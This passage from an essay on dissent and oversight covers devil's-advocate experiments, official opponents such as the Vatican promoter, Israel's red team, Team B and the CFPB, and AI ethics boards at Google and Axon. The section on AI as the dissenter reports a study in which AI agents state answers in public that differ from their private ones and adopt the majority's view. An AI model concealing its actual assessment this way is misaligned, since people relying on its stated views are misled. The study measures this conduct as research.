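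Earlier results were mixed. When Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985, 12 percent of the groups that were meant to disagree chose correctly, no better than the 24 percent of other groups that did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the experiment created too little disagreement, because at most 15 of its 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, a lone dissenter hardly helped. Only 5 percent of groups with one were right, compared with 50 percent of groups in which all three members disagreed and one favored the best option. But in the experiment on choosing a pilot, one dissenter helped as much as three-way disagreement. The best pilot stood out more clearly once the facts were shared, so the groups needed less discussion to find him. A lone skeptic may likewise be enough to expose an obvious fault that people have overlooked,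 but not one that takes many pieces of evidence to see.

*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) tested both dissent and training. Some groups learned about the tendency to dwell on information everyone already has, and others about the tendency to favor one's first choice. Each lesson included an exercise in which the group experienced the problem. The trained groups discussed more information, but their decisions were no better. Dissent improved decisions only in groups without training.

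Klocke also disagrees with Schulz-Hardt and colleagues about how dissent works. In the pilot experiment, disagreement made the discussion less one-sided. In Klocke's, it made people push their own favorites harder but judge the information they heard more fairly, and this private judgment was associated with better decisions. If Klocke is right, the minutes of a meeting are a poor guide to whether a skeptic has had any effect, because people may read the evidence differently after a heated argument and no differently after a balanced discussion.

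### Sincere and assigned dissent in real discussions

People in Nemeth's experiments read scripted messages, and real discussions may work differently. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) comes closest to a replication with real discussions. Its participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others contained a dissenting minority, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The experimenters checked whether the groups sought mainly information that supported their favorite option. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than the devil's advocate did, partly because it lowered the groups' confidence.

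The same design can test whether the two kinds of dissent work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups of three to divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. People often keep funding a failing course of action, or increase the funding, because they have already committed to it. This tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role may make it easier for people who already have doubts to voice them. An AI company that has spent a year and a large budget on a model is in a similar position, and a formal challenge there would probably help more if some of the people in the room already had doubts.

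### The case for the devil's advocate

Management researchers had been more favorable to assigned dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory experiments concluded that a devil's advocate improves decisions. Schwenk mainly compared the devil's advocate with an "expert" approach, in which people receive a specialist's plan and no critique of it, whereas Nemeth compared the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Their results therefore conflict less than they seem to, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

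The critics' roles also differed. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, one of Schwenk's own experiments, people received the expert advice or the devil's advocate treatment in writing or on videotape, then recommended a strategy for a company. A prepared critique can point out weaknesses the reader had missed, and it does not matter much whether its author is sincere. Nemeth held the arguments constant to isolate the effect of sincerity, but this also removed that advantage. She is fairly positive about written challenges. When Schlitz interviewed her for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praised an investment firm that spends several days writing a memo on why a purchase it has already decided on is wrong. She called this about as close as a group can get to sincere dissent without a dissenter.

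Later experiments support Schwenk's view that assigned dissent is better than none. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. Kasi (2018), in *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, put 148 people into groups of four to solve a problem about surviving at sea, and the groups with an assigned advocate gave more accurate answers. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better ones than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan.

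Waddell and colleagues also recorded more personal conflict in groups with a devil's advocate and warned that the conflict could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. Kasi found lower cohesion but no significant change in trust. Companies often choose assigned dissent to avoid bad feeling, so these findings remove much of its appeal. A company with no skeptics on its staff would probably do best to assign a written critique to someone with time to investigate.

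### Dissent in working teams

De Dreu and West (2001) surveyed teams in actual organizations, whose members, unlike those of laboratory groups, have to keep working together. Minority dissent was associated with more innovation, but only in teams whose members took a large part in decisions. The researchers argue that dissent stimulates new ideas, which a team turns into innovations only if its members can contribute to what it does. This favors giving skeptics a real part in decisions over just collecting their comments. However, taking part in decisions gives skeptics much less power than a veto would, and a survey cannot rule out that innovative teams tolerate more argument.

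Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement among senior managers about strategy. They found that such disagreement harms relationships, disrupts the exchange of information and leads to worse outcomes for the firm. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, disagreement brought out more information.

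The kind of disagreement probably explains much of this. Students choosing a pilot all wanted the best one and differed only because they had seen different facts. Executives who differ over strategy often want different things for the company, and pooling their information will not make them agree. Their dispute is more like a dispute with an overseer who has opposing values than with a skeptic. Executives also compete for budgets and promotions, so they have a reason to withhold facts. Some of the association could run the other way, since a company's failure can cause its managers to disagree. Samba and colleagues still give good reason not to assume that results from an afternoon's laboratory experiment will hold on a permanent committee.

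### AI as the dissenter

An AI model can play devil's advocate without straining friendships or getting tired, and several research groups have tried this. If Nemeth is right about sincerity, the model should be a weak dissenter, because people are unlikely to think it means what it says. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI devil's advocate on 96 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior," and the instructions steered the seniors toward a cautious option and the junior toward a bold one. The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Every group made one decision without AI and another with it.

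In some groups the AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, posted a counterargument after every eight messages. The juniors in these groups found the atmosphere more flexible and were somewhat more satisfied. In the other groups, the junior could also send the model private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know this was possible. These juniors participated more in the discussion, but felt less safe and less satisfied. Across the experiment, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. This shows how seldom the junior prevailed, not how often the groups were wrong, because neither option was correct.

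In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated with the AI because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought that if the outcome would be the same, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI. An AI ally may make a human skeptic's job more bearable, which matters for burnout, without making the skeptic more likely to win.

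Dissent can also fail in a group made up only of AI models. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave teams of AI agents hidden-profile problems and compared what each agent said publicly with its answer to a private query. Their mathematical model starts with a correct minority in a team. In each round, a minority agent hides its view with probability *c* and, if it does, then adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. When agents state their views, the disagreement prompts some to reconsider, which moves them toward the right answer at a net rate γ. The correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently if *c* < γ/(γ + *a*). With *a* at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the minority dies out if its members hide their views more than about 55 percent of the time.

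The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly reduced hiding. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents always to go along with the majority, discussion had almost no benefit. Forcing them always to speak up helped only one of the four models tested this way, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private. Models that reason at length before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's answer as their own, and switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful. Speaking up is not enough if the listeners have stopped reconsidering, and an outspoken human skeptic could likewise fail to change the minds of a company's captured management.

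### Power, careers and repeated dealings

Almost none of these dissenters could block a decision. The closest to a veto was in the pilot experiment, where any of the three members could hold out because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues required a unanimous decision. No group deadlocked, only five needed a reminder after 45 minutes, and the slowest finished in 55. But everybody wanted the right answer, which also entered them in a raffle for music vouchers, and nobody gained from deadlock. An overseer who opposes a project because of their values may prefer deadlock to any version of it. Because every group had the same rule, the results also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the power to hold out rather than from the disagreement itself.

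Evidence from juries suggests that people seldom use a veto. Nemeth told Schlitz that a jury's final verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90 percent of the time. American criminal juries generally have to be unanimous, so a single juror can block a verdict, yet most jurors in the minority eventually go along with the majority. A skeptic with a formal veto over an AI project would face the same pressure to go along, from people they see every day.

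Dissenters in the experiments also had very little at stake. The juniors in the Korean study risked part of a small payment, and in the end Lee and colleagues paid everyone the same. An AI skeptic may have to dissent for years, and dissent can be unpleasant even without money at stake. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt their sense of belonging was under threat.

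Few experiments follow a group for longer than a session. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers over time, but they used the devil's advocate as a planning technique and did not have to deal with a colleague who could block their work. Repetition could help a skeptic by teaching colleagues which objections to take seriously. But everyone could also lose patience, and Kasi suspects that a devil's advocate is better suited to single meetings than to lasting relationships.

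A veto might change how a group responds to dissent. A majority that can outvote a critic needs only to convince itself, which it can do by bolstering, but it has to convince a critic who can stop the project. Researchers could test this by repeating the pilot experiment with a majority vote in some groups and a veto for one member in others, and by paying some of the veto holders to prefer a bad candidate.

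## Opponents given official posts outside AI

Laboratory groups usually break up after an hour or two, but some institutions have kept an official opponent for decades or even centuries. These opponents differed in how much they believed in their opposition and how much power they had. A Vatican lawyer argued against would-be saints because it was his job, and the pope could overrule him. Two American officials took charge of an agency they thought should not exist, at least in its current form.

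### The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith

From 1587 the Catholic Church employed a lawyer, the promoter of the faith, to argue against declaring people saints. He became known as the devil's advocate. Tribunals collected testimony about the candidate's life and miracles, and a lawyer for the candidate's supporters presented the case. The promoter then put his objections in writing, even slight ones. He might question a witness's memory or suggest that a supposedly miraculous cure had a natural cause. The supporters had to answer him before the case could move on, and the pope made the final decision.

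The Promoter of the Faith had no veto, but the procedure was not valid without him, and each of his objections made work for the candidate's supporters. Nemeth found that people who face a devil's advocate tend to think up arguments for what they already believe. That does less harm in a trial, because the supporters have to convince judges as well as themselves. An AI company could copy this by making a project team answer a critic in writing before a body outside the team. It might then have less need for a sincere critic.

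Prospero Lambertini served as the Catholic Church's devil's advocate for about twenty years, wrote the standard treatise on canonization and became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740. One career is weak evidence, but it suggests that an official opponent can keep the goodwill of an institution whose basic aims he shares.

*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) replaced the trial with something closer to a historical inquiry, after bishops asked for a simpler process. Bishops now gather the evidence, and a Vatican official called a relator supervises the written study of the candidate. The promoter of the faith still exists, but his main job is no longer to oppose the candidate. He chairs the theologians who assess the study, and he also votes.

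John Paul II canonized 482 people between 1978 and 2005. Paul VI had canonized 84 in 15 years, and Pius XII 33 in 19. The total of 98 that writers often give for all earlier twentieth-century popes probably counts each group of martyrs as one, since Pius XII and Paul VI alone canonized 117 people.

The reform cannot explain the whole rise. The yearly rate had already more than tripled between Pius XII and Paul VI, while the devil's advocate was still at work. Three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 340 of the 482, and earlier popes had beatified the Koreans and the Vietnamese, the step before canonization, under the old rules. The Church also relaxed other requirements. It reduced the number of miracles needed at each step from the usual two to one, and it let a case open five years after a death, whereas Rome had formerly waited fifty years before judging a candidate's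 virtues. John Paul II, who issued the reform and decided the cases, wanted to honor saints from more countries and might have canonized many of the same people over a devil's advocate's objections. No one can count the false approvals, because there is no independent way to check who is a saint.

Some recent cases suggest what the Church lost. Critics of the 2002 canonization of Josemaría Escrivá, who founded the Catholic organization Opus Dei, complained that Opus Dei doctors had certified his miracles. The old promoter would have had to press such an objection. The Vatican can still call critics as witnesses, and it heard the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a book attacking Mother Teresa, before the pope beatified her in 2003. Hitchens believed in his case, but unlike the promoter, he could not require anyone to answer it.

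### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence borrowed the name for a unit it set up after the 1973 war, having misread Egyptian and Syrian preparations to attack. Israelis also call the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely." David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza wrote a history of it, *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate," 2023). They prefer to call the unit a *red team*, meaning people who attack a plan or system to find its faults.

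The unit can challenge the research division's assessments and send its papers to the intelligence chief, the army's commanders and the political leadership. Few critics inside an AI company have such good access. *Intelligence Supervision*, a book review by Kobi Michael for the Israeli security institute INSS, describes the unit's limits. The unit is tiny compared with the organization it checks, so it cannot read everything the researchers read. The researchers' assessments are often too vague to challenge. The unit was founded to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize," which erodes its relations with the researchers and can leave it out of discussions where it would be useful.

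The unit's influence also depends on the intelligence chief. Sternberg and his colleagues found that the unit was more effective when the chief trusted its head. The chief can also reorganize the unit, as Tamir Hayman did when he made it a civilian body, and may have a stake in the assessments it disputes. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how military intelligence had begun to recommend policies as well as describe threats, so a critic who disputed an assessment could also be disputing the chief's own policy advice.

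In September 2023 the unit's head disputed the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes on September 21 and 26 to the senior decision makers in the army and the government. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He repeated this at an annual intelligence meeting on September 26 and the next day in front of the intelligence chief. Hamas attacked on October 7. The officer described his warnings in a letter written that December, when he had strong reason to stress them, but many people had received the notes and could have contradicted him.

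The devil's advocate's superiors kept their view of Hamas, although other people had warned them too. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote a signals intelligence sergeant who wrote that Hamas had rehearsed a detailed attack plan. A lieutenant colonel replied to such warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The devil's advocate had a theory of why Hamas would attack, and the sergeant had evidence of how. This resembles the hidden profiles in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, in which the answer became clear only when people combined what they knew. Hanauer and Connell found that intelligence circulated informally and that dissenters remained outside any formal analysis, which made it harder to combine what each person knew.

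The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning assumptions, although the unit had existed for about fifty years. The unit could present its argument to everyone who mattered, but nobody had to respond. A duty to reply in writing, which helped in canonization, might have helped here too, since the commander would at least have had to say why the new evidence did not matter.

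A veto would have been an awkward remedy, because the unit was reviewing a belief rather than a project that could be stopped. The unit could have been allowed to veto moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, a shift that Hanauer and Connell count among the causes of the failure. But a unit whose job is to dispute assessments would find reasons to object to most such moves. Sternberg and his colleagues think the unit succeeds if it makes the researchers compete and state their assumptions, whether or not its predictions come true. That standard is reasonable for a unit that only argues, but October 2023 shows that it gives little protection against a mistaken approval.

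### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet forces, and these critics believed what they argued. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, had found weaknesses in the estimates and proposed that outside experts study the same secret material and write a rival assessment. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes three panels, which studied Soviet missile accuracy, air defenses and strategic aims. The panel on strategic aims caused the most argument and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

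Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, among those present. Pipes also recruited Paul Nitze, a well-known critic of arms agreements with Moscow. Paul Warnke, who later ran the US arms control agency, complained that everyone on the panel had made a career of alarm about the Soviet Union.

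In the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), Team B argued that the agency's analysts had counted Soviet weapons but misread Soviet intentions. The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to deter a nuclear war, while Team B thought those leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win one.

Later evidence contradicted several of Team B's claims about Soviet forces. Team B expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were about 235. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed a way to do so unnoticed, so a lack of evidence could never have reassured it.

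An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's own analysts had also repeatedly overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernize, in estimates from 1974 to 1986. In *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* (Los Angeles Times, 2004), Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, blamed Team B's hard-liners for rejecting the "unbiased and balanced judgments of intelligence professionals." The 1989 review suggests that this description was too generous to the professionals and that Team B pushed up estimates that were already too high.

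Team B found a real fault in the analysts' methods, even where its own conclusions were wrong. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an official comment on its work, called the charge of constant underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepted that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the panel's complaint that analysts looked at each weapons program in isolation, and argues that American intelligence still makes such mistakes.

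The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the episode but did not decide who was right about the Soviet Union. In its 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives*, the committee approved of outside review and found some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But it thought the exercise was less useful than it could have been because the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. The board could have corrected this by adding a panel that suspected the estimates were too high. An AI company would repeat the mistake if, for example, all its skeptics worried about runaway AI and none worried about surveillance.

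### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Unlike Team B, which could only write a report, the head of a US agency can drop the agency's cases, dismiss its staff and refuse its funding. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce the laws on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. In late 2017 President Trump made Mick Mulvaney its acting director. As a congressman, Mulvaney had sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau.

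Noll (2022), in *Administrative Sabotage*, uses Mulvaney as a leading example of an official who attacks the program he administers. Noll defines sabotage as occurring when an agency "deliberately seeks to kill or nullify a statutory program" that Congress has told it to run. Killing a program removes its legal force, while nullifying it leaves the law in place without practical effect. Sabotage differs from ordinary neglect in its intent. A tax agency that refuses to carry out audits Congress ordered is slacking, but if it also fires everyone who knows how to do them, it is sabotaging the program, because the next director cannot simply restart the audits.

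Noll also distinguishes sabotage from capture. An industry that controls its regulator may want it destroyed, or may prefer to keep it as protection against competitors. An official can also wreck an agency out of conviction, without any help from industry.

Mulvaney delayed or withdrew major rules, put political appointees alongside the bureau's senior staff and supported a lawsuit that challenged its structure. He also asked for no money for one quarter, explaining that the bureau had enough in reserve to cover its costs. Noll counts this request among the attacks, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a director who wanted a thrifty agency could have done the same.

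Mulvaney's defense was that "elections do have consequences." Noll replies that voters elect Congress too, and that a law needs the support of far more people than a president's opinion does. If the president wants to end the program, he can ask Congress to repeal it. Noll accepts that sabotage can be right in extreme cases, such as a president undermining the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. An overseer who quietly wrecked an AI system for hunting down dissidents could make a similar argument. That argument would justify the sabotage, but the overseer still wouldn't have reviewed the system in good faith.

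Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, went further when he ran the bureau in Trump's second term. The law lets the bureau draw on the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 2025 the administration argued that "earnings" meant profits and that the Federal Reserve had none, so the bureau could not lawfully ask for more money. According to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*, Vought told a House panel in July 2026 that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to curb its funding and powers.

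Courts have blocked much of this. In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funding (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*). Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). In June an appeals court stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). The appeals court sent the layoff plan back to a lower court for review (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*).

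Noll had expected courts to do little about sabotage. These rulings did more than he predicted, but they came slowly. The funding cutoff had almost closed the bureau a year before the Oregon ruling.

Mulvaney and Vought both ran the bureau as acting directors, so the Senate never voted on either appointment. When Vought's term ended in August 2026, another acting director took over, as Berry reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (2026). A company that lets outsiders choose its overseer could similarly bypass them by leaving the post vacant and appointing a temporary replacement.

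The bureau oversees others, so this is also a case of someone who dislikes oversight taking charge of it. The closest parallel in AI may be an enthusiast who takes over a safety board and dismisses its expert staff, rather than a hostile critic who blocks every model. Tests for sabotage should therefore cover people who approve too much as well as those who refuse too much.

### Telling sabotage from good-faith refusal

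Noll defines sabotage by intent, but judges avoid ruling on intent. Officials can easily invent a respectable reason for what they do, and judges are reluctant to probe the motives of another branch of government. Judges usually ask whether the agency has given a satisfactory explanation that fits the facts. A company could ask an AI reviewer similar questions without having to determine the reviewer's motives.

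| Question | At the bureau | In a review of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated reason fit the purpose of the post? | The funding cutoff rested on a legal theory that judges rejected | The reviewer cites a failed test, and others can check it |
| Is the standard consistent? | Rohit Chopra, the director until early 2025, had drawn money while the Federal Reserve was making losses | Similar systems have to meet the same error rate |
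| What would earn approval? | Mulvaney disliked the fact that the bureau existed | The reviewer names a passing result before the trial and keeps to it |
| Could the work resume later? | Mass layoffs would have outlasted the director | The team and its data stay in place during an appeal |
| Does the official accept the authority behind the post? | Vought openly asked Congress for changes, but also tried to cut off the money without them | The reviewer takes a dispute over aims to the board and does not stall |

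The stated reason is the easiest of these to fake. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, after evidence emerged that officials had gone looking for a justification. But the Court also said an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one. Noll thinks the ruling taught officials how to avoid getting caught, since they need only find a lawful aim and some evidence for it. The timing of a stated reason can help show whether it is the real one. If a reviewer decided in March to block a project and first mentioned its error rate in May, the error rate was probably not the reason for the decision.

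Asking reviewers what would earn their approval is harder to get around, because they commit themselves in advance by answering. A skeptic who doubts that a targeting system can tell a tank from a school bus can name an acceptable error rate. A saboteur who names one must either approve a system that meets it or visibly change the standard. A trial sometimes reveals a new danger that justifies changing the standard, so reviewers should be able to add a requirement, but they should have to explain which new fact justifies it.

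An honest overseer who opposes a project's aims may answer that nothing would earn approval. This is not sabotage if the overseer says so openly and the post allows objections to those aims. The developer then knows that another trial is pointless and that the dispute belongs with whoever decides the organization's purpose. Failing the test does not prove bad faith. No evidence could have reassured Team B about Soviet submarine detection, yet its members seem to have believed what they wrote.

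Counting refusals is a poor substitute for these questions. The independent skeptic in the earlier invented example refuses about 35 percent of the projects that reach review, and so would refuse five in a row by chance only about once in 200 times. Suppose one reviewer in 20 is a saboteur who refuses everything. After five straight refusals, the probability that the reviewer is a saboteur rises from 5 percent to about 91 percent. But if all five projects were bad, the independent skeptic would have refused all of them 59 percent of the time, and the probability that the reviewer is a saboteur is only about 8 percent. The count therefore means little unless somebody else knows how good the projects were. The company could test the reviewer by including old projects with known results among the new ones, provided the reviewer cannot recognize them.

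An organization without agreed tests will tend to see any refusal that harms it as sabotage. Critics also accused OpenAI's board of sabotage in 2023. The tests should be in place before the first refusal, and someone other than the developer should apply them.

Noll would put more effort into designing programs that are hard to sabotage than into general rules for catching saboteurs, because extra procedure also slows officials who are doing their jobs. The Oregon ruling supports him, because the judge did not have to decide why Vought had wanted to stop replenishing the bureau's funding before holding that its head must do so. The rules for an AI reviewer could likewise set a deadline for each decision, require written reasons and forbid the reviewer to break up a project team while an appeal is pending. Anyone can check whether the reviewer has broken rules like these without knowing the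 reviewer's motive.

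## Company ethics boards that could only advise

A critic who can only advise cannot sabotage a project by refusing it, because the company can go ahead anyway. Most technology companies that invite outsiders to examine their AI work have chosen this arrangement, but it is less clear that advice restrains them. Google closed its council before the first meeting, Axon announced a plan its board had never considered, and OpenAI told its advisers it would go ahead despite their concerns. However, Axon paused its project within days, and OpenAI shelved its own within months.

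### Google's external council

The council grew out of Google employees' protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze images with AI, which could have made drone strikes more accurate. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles, as Kowitt (2019) recounts in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*. On March 26, 2019, Google's head of global affairs announced an outside council to consider hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition (Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

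Google's board had eight members. Five were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company that worked on defense; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year, and Google promised to publish a summary of their discussions.

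According to *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), Google never intended the council to have executive control. The company wanted outsiders to "stress test" policies its own staff had written, and planned to spend the whole first meeting on its face recognition policy. It was looking for people close to skeptics. Google told Bryson that it had sought members who knew things it did not and would criticize it bluntly, but who would also change their minds when they learned something new.

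Google also wanted political breadth. Tech.co's *Google Disbands AI Committee Before First Meeting* quotes a tweet in which Bryson recalled asking about the company's right-leaning associations. Google replied that it needed diversity to be "convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP." MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) suggested that Google may have meant the council to appease critics on the right, and noted that its chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. A member can do much to reassure Republicans just by appearing on the list, but can test policies only by speaking up in meetings.

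On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter demanding that Google remove James, whom they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant." They pointed to tweets in which she opposed the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. By that evening 855 employees and 143 outsiders had signed, and more than 2,500 employees eventually did. In the letter, which Gizmodo printed in full, the employees rejected the defense that James brought "diversity of thought." They argued that AI does most harm to people who are already marginalized, and that representatives of those people should be central to the decisions.

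Acquisti had already withdrawn on March 30, writing that the council was not the right forum for him. Gibbens also drew objections because of her defense work. On April 4 Google ended the council, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment." Later that month Meredith Whittaker, who had signed the letter, and another employee accused Google of retaliating against them for organizing. Google denied it (Kowitt (2019), *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

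James was a value-opposed overseer in that she rejected some of the values Google professed, but she does not seem to have opposed its AI projects. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she wrote that she had joined to offer a conservative's perspective and to test her thinking on people who might disagree. She might well have approved military work that many employees wanted to stop. An overseer with opposed values can therefore be more lenient than the people who object to her, and a company that appoints one should not assume that the review will be stricter.

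The signatories wanted people from vulnerable communities, as Sahoo and colleagues do for military AI, rather than a council of neutral experts. Their best argument against James was that some AI systems misidentify transgender people, and an adviser who opposes legal protection for them might not consider that much of a fault. James replied that the other members could have questioned her about her views and might have understood her better. She was one of eight members, and the council had no power to decide anything, so she could hardly have imposed those views on Google. But the council never met, so nobody found out how she would have judged a project.

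Google's face recognition policy therefore went without its day of outside criticism. Bryson thought this would leave everyone less safe, including the groups the petitioners wanted to protect. That is probably too strong, because Google could have ignored the council's advice. The staff turned out to have more power than the council, since they made it unworkable in a few days despite having no formal say over its membership.

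In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued that an ethics council needs the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought four meetings a year were too few to affect products that change so quickly, and criticized Google for not explaining how it chose the members. A veto would have answered the complaint that the council was for show, but it would probably have made the fight over James worse, because people who objected to her giving advice would have objected even more to her having a veto.

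### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that lasted long enough to influence several products. Its members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. The board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, did research for the board and drafted its reports.

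Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists what the board achieved through advice alone. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool for collecting social media data and supported laws to control license plate readers. It also set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products, after the board insisted that Axon's real customers were the communities rather than the police. Although Axon rejected the board's advice on other occasions, the facial recognition decision was a substantial result for a board with no power to block projects. It shows that a company will sometimes give up a product because its advisers object.

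Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend against the pilot. Because the members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

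On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras that streamed live video and AI meant to detect attacks. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*).

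Smith said he wanted to start a public conversation, and that the slow police response in Uvalde had appalled him. Friedman replied, in Balsamo (2022), *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, that Axon could not have a product ready for a couple of years, so a few more weeks of consultation would have done no harm. Any claim that a project is too urgent to review can be tested by asking whether there is a finished product for the review to delay. A company can fairly complain about a three-month delay to a safety fix that is ready to install, but not about a delay to announcing a product it hasn't built.

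On June 6, nine of the board's twelve members resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner." Schuett and colleagues give the board's size as eleven, based on its 2019 report, but twelve people voted on the pilot. Only eight voted against it, so at least one of the nine who resigned did not. That person may have been willing to see an armed drone tested under strict limits, but would not stay on a board that the company bypassed.

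Axon paused the project the same day. The resignations were probably a large part of the reason, because Axon sells to public agencies and nine respected experts had just told those agencies not to trust it. The plan had also drawn wider criticism, which Smith acknowledged when he said the discussion had given him a deeper appreciation of the issues. The resignations had more effect than the board's vote. But members can resign only once, and then they no longer learn what the company is planning. The nine valued that knowledge because it had let them warn the public and lawmakers about products that did not yet exist.

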